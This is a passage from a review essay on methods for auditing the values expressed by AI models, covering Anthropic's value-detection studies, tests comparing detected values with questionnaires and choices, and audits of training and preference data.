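Anthropic's evidence that the labels reflect something real is that the profiles match the impressions of users and staff. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and the company had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The Decoder objects that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions isn't an independent check. The users' comments are better evidence, but they don't help check the results for different languages, since few people can compare Claude in Hindi with Claude in Russian.

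The Decoder reports that the researchers tested the languages separately, reviewing labels by hand and translating 800 conversations into eight languages. Because a translated conversation has the same content in every language, any consistent change in its labels must come from the detector or the translation. If the Hindi version of a conversation got more warmth labels than the English one, the finding about Hindi would be in doubt. The Decoder gives no figures for the result and says that Anthropic doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

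This is the right kind of test, but it covers fewer than half of the 20 languages. Translated replies may also lack features that cause trouble for the detector in replies originally written in those languages. For example, Claude may use polite formulas in Hindi that no translator would add when translating an English reply, so the test would not show how the detector handles them.

A more direct answer would be to have models from several companies label the same conversations. In *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present themselves in different relationships, twelve language models rated how strongly people expressed each of the ten Schwartz values in 245 conversations. Pairs of models largely agreed on how the values ranked in the average profile for each type of relationship, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81. They differed by an average of 0.84 points on single ratings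 from 1 to 5. An audit that reports only averages may therefore depend less on the choice of labelling model than one that flags single conversations. However, the models were rating people, so the study can't show whether a model is biased when it rates the output of models in its own family.

Anthropic can't easily send private conversations to its competitors, but it could run an open-weight model from another company on its own computers. Huang and colleagues published their extraction prompts, so outsiders could also apply them to public chat logs and compare several labelling models.

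### Letting outside researchers ask the questions

Companies usually decide what to study in their own data and what to publish. In Situational Intelligence's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026), the researcher Anka Reuel says of their usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a pilot that gave three outside groups some access to its usage data: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technologies, an Oxford laboratory that studies human information processing, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data.

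The groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and sorts open-ended answers into clusters. Researchers receive only the totals and a description of each cluster.

None of the three studies was mainly about values, though the Oxford group's came close. Its early results show that Claude's warmth tends to go with positive feelings in users, and that users push back more in conversations where Claude refuses or disagrees. The group can't yet tell which comes first. If cheerful users make Claude warmer, users' cheerfulness could also explain some of the differences between languages in Anthropic's study.

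The agreements let Anthropic review the work only for privacy, confidential information, material that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. The groups are free to publish findings that embarrass the company. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's clusters because those clusters described how users had got round its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

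The wording of questions was a bigger problem. A poorly worded question can lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and such mistakes are hard to notice because nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But people use chatbots more casually in WildChat than in the Claude data, and some questions that worked on the first failed on the second. Anthropic deleted all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled the tool.

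The appendix also gives advice that applies to any audit that uses a labelling model. If a question requires Claude to judge every conversation, it will do so even without evidence. For example, when asked about users' attitudes to running, it might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running. Questions about problems carry the same risk, so researchers should always include an answer such as "nothing notable". The tool also tends to describe clusters too negatively, and may label simple agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Its instructions are slightly weighted towards descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear.

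Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed categories to estimate how common something is, and using open-ended clusters only to find examples of what each category contains. The published accuracy figures for Clio apply to topics. In that work, nobody validated Clio's judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, and Anthropic warns researchers not to cite the figures in support of such results.

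An outside group could use this system to audit values, for instance by asking Claude whether the assistant encourages the user to put family before work, with "yes", "no" and "not relevant" as options. The group would control the definition, which settles many disputes about what a label means. It would still depend on Anthropic to draw the sample and on Claude to apply the labels, and it couldn't check any of the labels against the text. Users could donate some conversations for people to read and label, so that the group could estimate Claude's error rates for its question.

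### Other companies' models

When the 2025 study came out, Saffron Huang told VentureBeat that she hoped other AI labs would do similar research on their own models. It is hard to compare companies using real conversations, because each company holds its own logs and their users ask different things.

Giving several models the same generated questions ensures that differences in their answers don't come from differences in the questions. Sina's *ChatGPT、豆包集体翻车* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which Anthropic researchers generated more than 300,000 user requests where values conflict and gave them to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. But the test doesn't measure how often users face such conflicts, and a value that matters greatly in the generated requests may rarely come up in practice.

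WildChat, another option, is a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, so anyone can run a value detector on it and read the replies behind each label. Its users are not typical, and it covers older models. An auditor could still use it to measure how the detector performs on real replies from another company's models, and could give the users' questions to current models so that every model answers the same human-written requests.

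## Whether values detected in text match a model's survey answers and choices

An auditor who finds security in most of a chatbot's career advice, and stimulation in very little of it, may conclude that the chatbot favours safe choices. If so, the chatbot should still bring up security when a user rewords the question or wants a longer answer. It should also rate security highly on a values questionnaire and pick the safer job when it has to choose between two. Psychologists check tests for people in much the same way, calling a test reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

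### Short answers and long ones

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values in short and long answers from five families of small open models. They used DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two actions and a list of the values behind each action. In one, Emma has to decide whether to make her health status public. The values behind doing so include honesty and courage, and the values behind not doing so are privacy and independence.

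For the short answers, the models only chose an action. A choice to disclose, for example, doesn't show whether honesty or courage mattered more, so Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, an algorithm that estimates the skill of individual players from the results of team games. They treated the values as players, so a value that is often on the side of the chosen action gets a high score.

For the long answers, the models gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values they preferred. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared. If privacy first appeared in the second of ten arguments in one answer and in the sixth of ten in another, its score would be −(0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = −0.4.

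Scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Scores from long answers of different lengths also matched poorly, although those from answers with 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to those from answers with 5. Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, improved consistency only modestly.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from the method. The short-answer scores rely on the dataset's lists of values and the long-answer scores on GPT-4o's labels, and a small model may fail to put its preferred values first. Still, an auditor comparing a terse chatbot with a wordy one should use replies of similar length, or the difference in length may be mistaken for a difference in values.

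Nair and Wang also found that arguments for a model's less preferred values tended to be more specific, partly because the models added counterarguments. In one answer, Qwen2 argued for avoiding conflict with a friend, then objected that this fit poorly with respect and trust. A detector that counts sentences about a value without checking whether they support or oppose it would count that objection in favor of avoiding conflict.

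### Questionnaires and moral vignettes

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two tests of prejudice. The models' answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded items or changed the punctuation, but much less stable when they reversed the order of the answer options.

They then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in more realistic tasks. For the moral foundations, the models advised people on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice affirmed the relevant foundation. None of the three tests predicted behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative: models that appeared less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in reference letters or housing recommendations. With only 17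 models, the exact correlations are uncertain. GPT-4o's judgements of the advice also contain errors, which could hide a weak link between the questionnaire and the advice.

Vignettes are more concrete than questionnaire items. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. The models rated how wrong each action was from 0 to 4. This method needs no detector. Every model judges the same scenes, which a nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated.

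On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty. For almost all the companies, newer and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

Kirgis also measured the moral vocabulary in the models' explanations of their ratings, and it broadly matched the ratings. For example, xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But this is an easy test of agreement, because each model was explaining a rating it had just given to a scene designed to involve one moral foundation.

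The ratings also have to reflect the model's values beyond the vignettes. A model can rate disloyalty as only mildly wrong in a vignette and still advise users to stand by their friends. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty in these vignettes. If so, the low ratings may reflect training for honesty more than the model's view of loyalty.

### Scoring free text instead of asking questions

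Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, replaced the questionnaire with text that the person or model has written. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, has four steps:

1. A language model extracts short statements that reveal a value, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. Ye and colleagues call these perceptions.
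2. ValueLlama, a small model they trained for this purpose, estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value.
3. If it is, ValueLlama estimates the probabilities that the statement supports and opposes the value. The score is P(support) − P(oppose), so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.7. Statements that it classes as neutral get no score.
4. The scores for each value are averaged over all the statements.

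In a questionnaire, researchers write the statements and respondents say whether they agree. Automated value detection takes the statements from the text itself, so researchers have to assume that the author agrees with them. This assumption is reasonable for a personal blog but riskier for a chatbot reply that lists other people's views.

Ye and colleagues tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire items about 50 values it had not trained on. It was right about relevance for 90.0% and about direction for 91.5%. They then scored 791 blogs with ValueLlama and with an established dictionary of value words. For the four broad values that both tools measure, the correlations between their scores were only 0.04 to 0.09. Ye and colleagues consider the results support for their method because most of the correlations had the expected sign. But even a correlation of 0.09 means one score accounts for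 less than 1% of the variation in the other, and with 791 blogs, three of the four correlations could easily be due to chance. The dictionary may well be the worse tool, since it misses implied values, but then agreement with it would be poor evidence for ValueLlama.

The results for 17 language models look better. Values that should go together in theory had an average correlation of 0.57 with the new method and 0.21 with questionnaires. On the questionnaires, nearly all the Schwartz values rose and fell together, apparently because some models rated everything highly. However, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that ValueLlama learned during training how values relate to each other. Some of the expected pattern may therefore come from the detector rather than the models.

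The new scores also predicted which of two models was safer 85.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for questionnaire scores and 50% for guessing. This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the texts it scored were answers to prompts from the safety benchmark's own collection, while the questionnaires were unrelated to safety.

In *CLAVE*, Yao, Yi and Xie (2024) tested their detector against human labels instead. CLAVE is the two-model detector used in *Value Compass Benchmarks*. Its large model builds a pool of general ideas, such as discouraging illegal activities, from labelled examples and matches each new text to ideas in that pool. The small model then classifies the text as adhering to a value, opposing it or being unrelated to it.

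Yao and colleagues collected more than 13,000 labelled examples, many of them replies from language models, and used just under half for testing. CLAVE with a small Mistral model was right about Schwartz values 75% of the time, compared with 54% for a plain prompt and 60% for the combined answers of three crowd workers. For moral foundations in texts from a new source, it was right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for the crowd workers. The Schwartz examples came from adversarial questions, such as requests for help with violence. A detector can learn from these that refusing such a request supports security without learning to recognise security in career advice.

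CLAVE's accuracy measures how well it identifies the values annotators find in a text. Generative Psychometrics for Values goes further by treating the average of many judgements about text as a measure of the author's values. Neither study compared its scores with a model's choices between values.

### Does advice follow the values a model states?

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit and colleagues tested whether the values models state match the values detected in their advice. They used 4,941 dilemmas that didn't name any values. For each dilemma, a model first stated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten Schwartz values. It also wrote advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning.

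Their two-stage judge then labelled the advice, with GPT-4.1-mini finding the values and GPT-4.1 determining their direction. On 240 examples, the judge agreed with people at a kappa of about 0.62. Two people agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.75 for which values were present and 0.81 when direction was included.

The table shows how well stated values matched the advice for 500 of the dilemmas, measured by macro-F1 over the three labels:

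| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning made the match worse for three of the four models. Stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice, while security and universalism more often carried over into the advice. An audit of the reasoning would therefore find a different mix of values from an audit of the replies.

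The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Even a perfectly consistent model would score below 1 because of the judge's errors. This is also one of the measures that merge "neutral" with "absent", so it counts a mismatch when a model says that tradition should be encouraged but then uses a short reply to address something more urgent.

Macro-F1 can also be low for values that a model nearly always endorses, even when its stated values and advice usually agree. Suppose a model's stated values favor encouraging benevolence in 95 of 100 dilemmas and staying neutral in the other five. Its advice also encourages benevolence in 95, but is neutral in a different five. Stated value and advice agree in 90 dilemmas, yet macro-F1 is only 0.47 because the score for "neutral" is zero. If the unused "discourage" label also counts as zero, macro-F1 falls to 0.32. This may help explain why benevolence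 and self-direction, which GPT-4o endorsed very often, scored close to random.

The answer format can also create or hide a gap between the values a model states and the choices it makes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared models' answers to abstract questions about values with their choices in concrete scenarios. When the models could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, the correlation with their forced choices in the scenarios rose substantially. When they could also decline to choose in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation fell to about zero or below.

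Models' choices can also be too similar to tell the models apart. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten models from different developers had nearly identical value profiles based on their choices in scenarios, with a correlation of about 1.0. If a text audit finds differences between two of these models, these scenarios can't be used to check whether the differences are real.

### One set of situations, several measurements

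In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) measured 35 versions of open-weight models in several ways. All the measurements except the questionnaire used the same 5,144 situations.

| Layer | What the model does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Answers Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire |
| L1 | Rates each prewritten response separately |
| L2 | Chooses between two prewritten responses, shown in both orders |
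| L3 | Writes its own answer |
| L2* | Chooses between its own answer and a prewritten one |

Ratings predicted choices fairly well. In the 17 versions with enough usable data, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ten of the 17 passed all the researchers' checks, which included consistent results across the four collections the situations came from.

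Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the ten Schwartz values for each model in each layer. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.04 between the questionnaire and free answers. For example, GLM-4.7's top two values were stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers, so an average of the three rankings would not accurately describe any of them.

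Detector errors could produce part of this pattern. A standard formula shows how they weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and the free-text labels 0.5 (invented figures), a perfect match between the underlying values would appear as a correlation of only 0.63. Ratings and choices also match each other more closely than they otherwise would, because both profiles depend on labels for the same prewritten responses and so share the same labelling errors.

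Chetvergov and colleagues ran five detection methods on the same free answers and got unstable labels. The ValueLlama-based method found no value in 47% of the answers, while FULCRA found several values in 96%. ValueLlama's strongest value matched the value chosen by a DeBERTa classifier in only 31% of answers. Three annotators labelled 200 answers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.42. FULCRA came closest to their majority labels, with an F1 of 0.81 on the 91 answers available for that comparison. No model had enough usable value labels in all four collections to meet the researchers' standard for comparing profiles, so the correlations involving free answers are only exploratory.

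Models were much more consistent when choosing between their own answer and a prewritten one. All 17 versions that met the criteria preferred their own, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. This preference doesn't necessarily reflect values, because a model may prefer its own style or have written a more detailed answer.

One of the four collections comes from *Value Portrait* (2025), which links responses to values without judging what the text expresses. People rated how closely each response resembled their own thoughts, and the study kept a response for a value only if these ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with how strongly the raters held that value. Chetvergov and colleagues compared these links with the values their five methods detected in the same responses, and the typical correlation was near zero. A detector may therefore not mark a response for security even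 if it appeals to people who value security.

### Do human value theories fit AI systems?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that interpreting a model's scores on human tests as human traits is an "ontological error". They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and treating any number it may show as a pulse, which the robot doesn't have.

Their argument rests on how psychologists link answers to traits:

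answer to item i = αᵢ + λᵢ × trait + noise

αᵢ is the baseline for the item, and λᵢ is how strongly the trait affects the answer. In people, answers to several items about security may rise and fall together because one concern drives them all. A model's answers may follow other patterns, and then the same total score has a different meaning. Before comparing people and models, researchers need to establish measurement invariance, which means that people and models with the same level of the trait would give the same distribution of answers.

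Similar averages don't establish that values detected in a model's text match its survey answers, because a model can get an ordinary survey average while ignoring the content of the questions. For example, if agreement counts against the trait on half the items, a model that answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5 scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other. Its average is 3, which is close to typical human averages on personality tests.

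This objection applies to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which used about 31.8 million queries to 106 models to estimate what it calls their intrinsic values. It converts answers to social survey questions into scores for the ten Schwartz values. The large number of queries makes the scores precise, but it doesn't establish that a score means the same for a model as for a person.

The objection, like Huang and colleagues' doubts about value questionnaires, is weaker against text labels. It still applies when an auditor adds up the labels and compares the total with a human population, or assumes that a model that scores high on security must score low on stimulation because the two values are far apart on Schwartz's circle.

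One possible remedy is a theory built from what models write. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, using 33 models, each with 21 prompts that gave it different values to express. Its five factors are social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. On one index of how well a theory fits the data, where 1 is perfect, the new system scored 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. Psychologists usually look for at least 0.90, so none of them fits well, and on another index the new system was slightly worse than both of Schwartz's. Because the prompts told the models which values to express, the factors may describe role-play better than ordinary replies.

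There is some evidence that text labels pick up more than wording. For *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini sort model answers by whether they expressed a given value. They then subtracted the model's average internal activations for answers without the value from those for answers with it:

value direction = mean activation with the value − mean activation without it

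Adding this direction while a model answered Schwartz's questionnaire shifted its answers towards the value, and the effect carried over to other languages. So the text labels correspond to something inside the model that can influence its survey answers. But the researchers imposed the change themselves, so the result doesn't establish that the model has a stable preference. The directions from ordinary answers overlapped only partly with those from answers where a prompt specified the value, which is another reason not to generalise from role-play.

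Other researchers focus on users and treat the text itself as the right thing to study. Kirgis argues that people will treat models as if they were moral agents, whatever happens inside them, and Nair and Wang warn that the way models argue for values could steer users. *ContextAdapt* (2026) takes this approach by classifying the justifications models give, for instance as a professional rule or a general moral intuition, without claiming they reveal the models' reasoning. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) similarly uses Schwartz values without claiming anything about models' psychological states.

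This is a good reason to keep human categories, since the readers are human. But neither Kirgis nor Nair and Wang tested whether expressed values change what readers think or do. The near-zero correlations with *Value Portrait* suggest that detectors are poor at predicting which readers a reply will appeal to.

### Which audit conclusions survive

The two views agree about simple counts but differ on what else an auditor can infer from them:

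| Audit conclusion | If labels describe only text | If expressed values affect users |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the replies express care | Holds, if the auditor has corrected for detector errors | Holds, and describes what users encounter |
| Model A expresses care more often than model B on the same requests | Holds, if the auditor used separate error rates for each model | Holds, and may matter when choosing a model |
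| Model A makes its users more caring | Doesn't follow | Possible, but needs an experiment with users |
| Model A values care more than most Americans do | Doesn't follow without measurement invariance | Doesn't follow, and isn't needed to study effects on users |
| Model A will choose the caring option | Needs a test of choices | Needs a test of choices |

Anthropic's finding that Claude's replies are warmer in Hindi than in English is a conclusion of the second kind, except that it compares languages instead of models. If the detector works equally well in both languages, the finding is an accurate description of the replies on either view. Those who think expressed values matter to users have a further reason to investigate it. For example, they could show people both versions of feedback on a business plan and ask whether they would still invest.

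If a value label means that the system acts on the value, auditors need evidence from the system's choices. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot steers people towards safe jobs can give it pairs of job offers, vary which offer is the safe one, and present each pair in both orders. The auditor should let the chatbot answer "it depends" and report how often it does so separately from its choices.

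## Auditing the values in training data

An audit of outputs can find a pattern, such as Claude's greater warmth in Hindi than in English, without explaining it. Examining the training data might help find the cause. Auditors can also examine the data before training begins, when problems are still easy to fix.

Models learn from three kinds of data, and a value label means something different in each. The largest is pretraining text, mostly web pages, from which the model learns to predict the next token. It learns to continue both a sermon and a parody of one, so it can express the values that are common in this text but might not express them as an assistant.

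The model next learns to imitate example answers. Counting values is most useful for this data, because training makes the whole answer more likely, including any values in it. Preference data contain pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked. Training on them makes the model favour whatever distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, so values that both answers express have little effect.

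### Counting differences within pairs

The usual model of preference data gives each answer a hidden score, called its reward, r:

P(A is chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose expressing care adds an amount w to an answer's reward. If both answers express care, w cancels out when their rewards are compared. The model can therefore learn about w only from pairs in which just one answer expresses care.

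These invented counts are for 1,000 pairs:

| Value | All chosen answers | All rejected answers | Only the chosen answer | Only the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 600 | 590 | 60 | 50 |
| Security | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Tradition | 40 | 10 | 35 | 5 |

Care is the most common value, but in only 110 pairs does one answer express it and the other not. The answer expressing care won 55% of those pairs. Tradition is rare, but the answer expressing it won in 35 of 40 pairs. A model trained on these data would probably learn to favour tradition more strongly than care.

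The equal totals for security could mean that annotators were indifferent to it, or that they wanted it in answers about pensions and disliked it in answers about travel. In the second case, a model could learn both rules. In the real preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected answers were refusals. That figure alone can't show whether annotators ignored refusals or liked them for some requests and disliked them for others. To find out, an auditor would have to compare chosen and rejected answers separately for each kind of request.

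Detector errors also matter more here than in a simple count. If errors are independent, the 35.8% false positive rate for care from the earlier example means that the detector would mark exactly one answer in 46% of the pairs where neither expresses care (2 × 0.358 × 0.642). These false positives would fall on the chosen and rejected answers equally often, which would hide much of any real preference.

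### Value Imprint and its seven categories

Obi, Pant and colleagues audited three public datasets that developers use to train assistants in *Value Imprint* (2024). To build their own list of values, they searched nine journals, mostly of philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value" and found 2,361 papers. They removed duplicates, papers they couldn't access, items that weren't research articles and papers with no clear relevance to AI, which left 120. They identified the main value each paper discussed, then grouped these values into seven categories. They acknowledge that the list focuses on Western values.

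Two of the categories concern information. "Information seeking" covers facts for immediate use, and "wisdom and knowledge" covers deeper understanding. The other five are duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice and human or animal rights.

Five researchers labelled 6,501 texts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Each text was a user's request with the assistant's reply, and received one label. After several rounds of discussion, they had independently labelled 200 texts and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, which is very high agreement for value labels.

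They then trained a RoBERTa classifier on these labels. It was about 80% accurate, with F1 scores from 0.63 for empathy and helpfulness to 0.88 for justice and rights. When people checked 500 of its labels, they judged 84% correct. The classifier labelled all 338,704 texts in hh-rlhf, 19,578 from OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons (answers that a model wrote with the help of web searches) and 52,002 from Alpaca GPT-4-LLM (GPT-4's answers to a wide range of instructions). The table gives the shares for the two largest categories and the smallest:

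| Dataset | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf, labelled by people | 30.75% | 36.96% | 3.12% |
| hh-rlhf, chosen | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| hh-rlhf, rejected | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4-LLM | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour useful information and underrepresent prosocial and democratic values. They argue that this could limit how well a model handles situations that call for empathy or democratic reasoning. They also argue that models for fields such as medicine should meet minimum standards for the relevant values. They accept that the imbalance may not make a model worse for every use.

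The labels often describe the request more than the values in the answer. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel is labelled "wisdom and knowledge", and one about where to get a flu jab is labelled "information seeking". These categories therefore have high shares partly because people mostly ask assistants for information.

A text can even be labeled with a value it violates. The researchers found a chosen answer labeled with civility and tolerance that went along with a request to make society less beneficial to women. They rightly use this example to argue that developers should audit preference data before training on it.

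The most important comparison is between chosen and rejected answers, and their percentages are nearly identical. But the two texts in each hh-rlhf pair share the same request and any earlier conversation, and differ only in the last reply. The classifier used at most 128 tokens of each text, so in longer conversations it may never have processed that reply. The similar percentages are therefore weak evidence that annotators' choices had nothing to do with values. The other two datasets don't allow this comparison. For WebGPT, the researchers used only the first answer in each pair, whether or not people had preferred it, and Alpaca has no rejected answers.

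A frequency count can still show what a dataset lacks. In the WebGPT data, 0.04% is about eight texts, so they would give a model almost no training on questions about rights. But the count can't show that the trained model will give rights little weight. The 1.76% in hh-rlhf is nearly 3,000 pairs, and if annotators mostly preferred the answer that respected someone's rights, the model could learn a strong preference for such answers. The model may also have learned a lot about rights from pretraining text.

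### Finding preferences without a fixed list

A fixed list can also miss what annotators were responding to. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early alternative, in which a language model proposes written principles that could explain people's choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start instead from the differences between the answers:

1. A text-embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's.
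2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.
3. A language model describes each feature in words after comparing five pairs in which it is strong. Another model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those labels match its values better than chance would.
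4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of being chosen, while controlling for the difference in length:

P(A is chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

The first three steps identify the ways the answers differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. The fourth finds the differences that predict people's choices, which they call expressed preferences. People can't express a preference between secular and traditional values if both answers are always secular.

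Annotators for two newer datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they brought up social justice. An auditor can check how the answers differ before anyone pays for preference labels.

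Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, a network trained to score answers. Of the explanations annotators wrote for their choices, 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method therefore captures much, but far from all, of what can be predicted. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because the embeddings probably don't capture correctness.

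*Value Imprint* found nearly identical shares in the two columns of hh-rlhf, but this method found clear preferences there. Answers that complied with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win. On the voting site LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), the strongest preference was against refusals, which were 31 percentage points less likely to win. The refusals that scored highest on this feature were mostly correct refusals of toxic requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets would therefore be training on conflicting preferences.

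A feature can predict annotators' choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In most of the examples the researchers read, sustainability was irrelevant to the question. Annotators probably disliked the digression, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid the topic even when it matters. An auditor who saw only the figure would wrongly conclude that the annotators disliked sustainability, but the figure would still be a useful warning about the model.

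### Political stances in pretraining text

Pretraining collections are too large to label in full, so auditors have to take samples. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for the models OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They looked for political positions instead of moral foundations or Schwartz values. They classified between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. For eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, they also calculated a stance score:

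stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The score is 0.5 when 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, and also when three support it and one opposes it, so the score doesn't measure how much material the model had to learn from.

Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data, 6.3 times as common in OLMo's example answers and 4.5 times as common in its preference data. The preference data figure combines chosen and rejected answers, so it doesn't show whether the chosen ones were further left.

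The classifier marked only about 5% of pretraining documents as having a political leaning, so false positives are a concern. In a test on news articles, it wrongly gave 14% of neutral ones a leaning. The rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, or it would have marked more of the pretraining documents, but the published tests don't show how much lower. A separate check, based on the known leanings of the news sites in the data, supports the finding that left-leaning material is more common.

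The researchers then asked the models about 239 policy statements, with many rewordings, and compared the answers with the data. Across the eight issues, a model's stances correlated with those in its training data at 0.88 on average. Ceron and colleagues say this correlation doesn't establish cause. It also can't identify the source of a model's views, because the stances in the four pretraining datasets correlated with each other at 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own.

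Other evidence suggests that models at least learn to distinguish values during pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of models that have only been pretrained separate all five moral foundations, most clearly authority and least clearly loyalty. Later training changes some of this structure. But a model that can distinguish authority from care doesn't necessarily favour either.

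### Changing the data and measuring the result

To find out whether the data cause a model's values, researchers have to change the data, retrain the model and measure what happens. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this for example answers and preference data. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers call the change in the average probability "drift":

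drift = probability after training − probability before training

Training on example answers changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. In this case, a simple count of stances in the training data predicted the direction of the change. Among examples similar to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral, most of them apparently refusals, and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The datasets also differ in size and style, so stance may not account for the whole effect.

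Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard preference datasets, hh-rlhf and UltraFeedback, and reported little or no drift. They attribute this to a small "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar stances. To test this explanation, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They used two versions of the data, one in which the supporting answer was always the chosen one and one in which the opposing answer was.

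They trained on both versions with three common algorithms. PPO trains a reward model on the pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. DPO trains directly on the pairs and measures changes relative to the starting model. SimPO also trains directly on the pairs, but only until the chosen answer is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. For the smaller Llama model, the drift on immigration was:

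| Algorithm | Support, when supporting answers won | Opposition, when opposing answers won |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |

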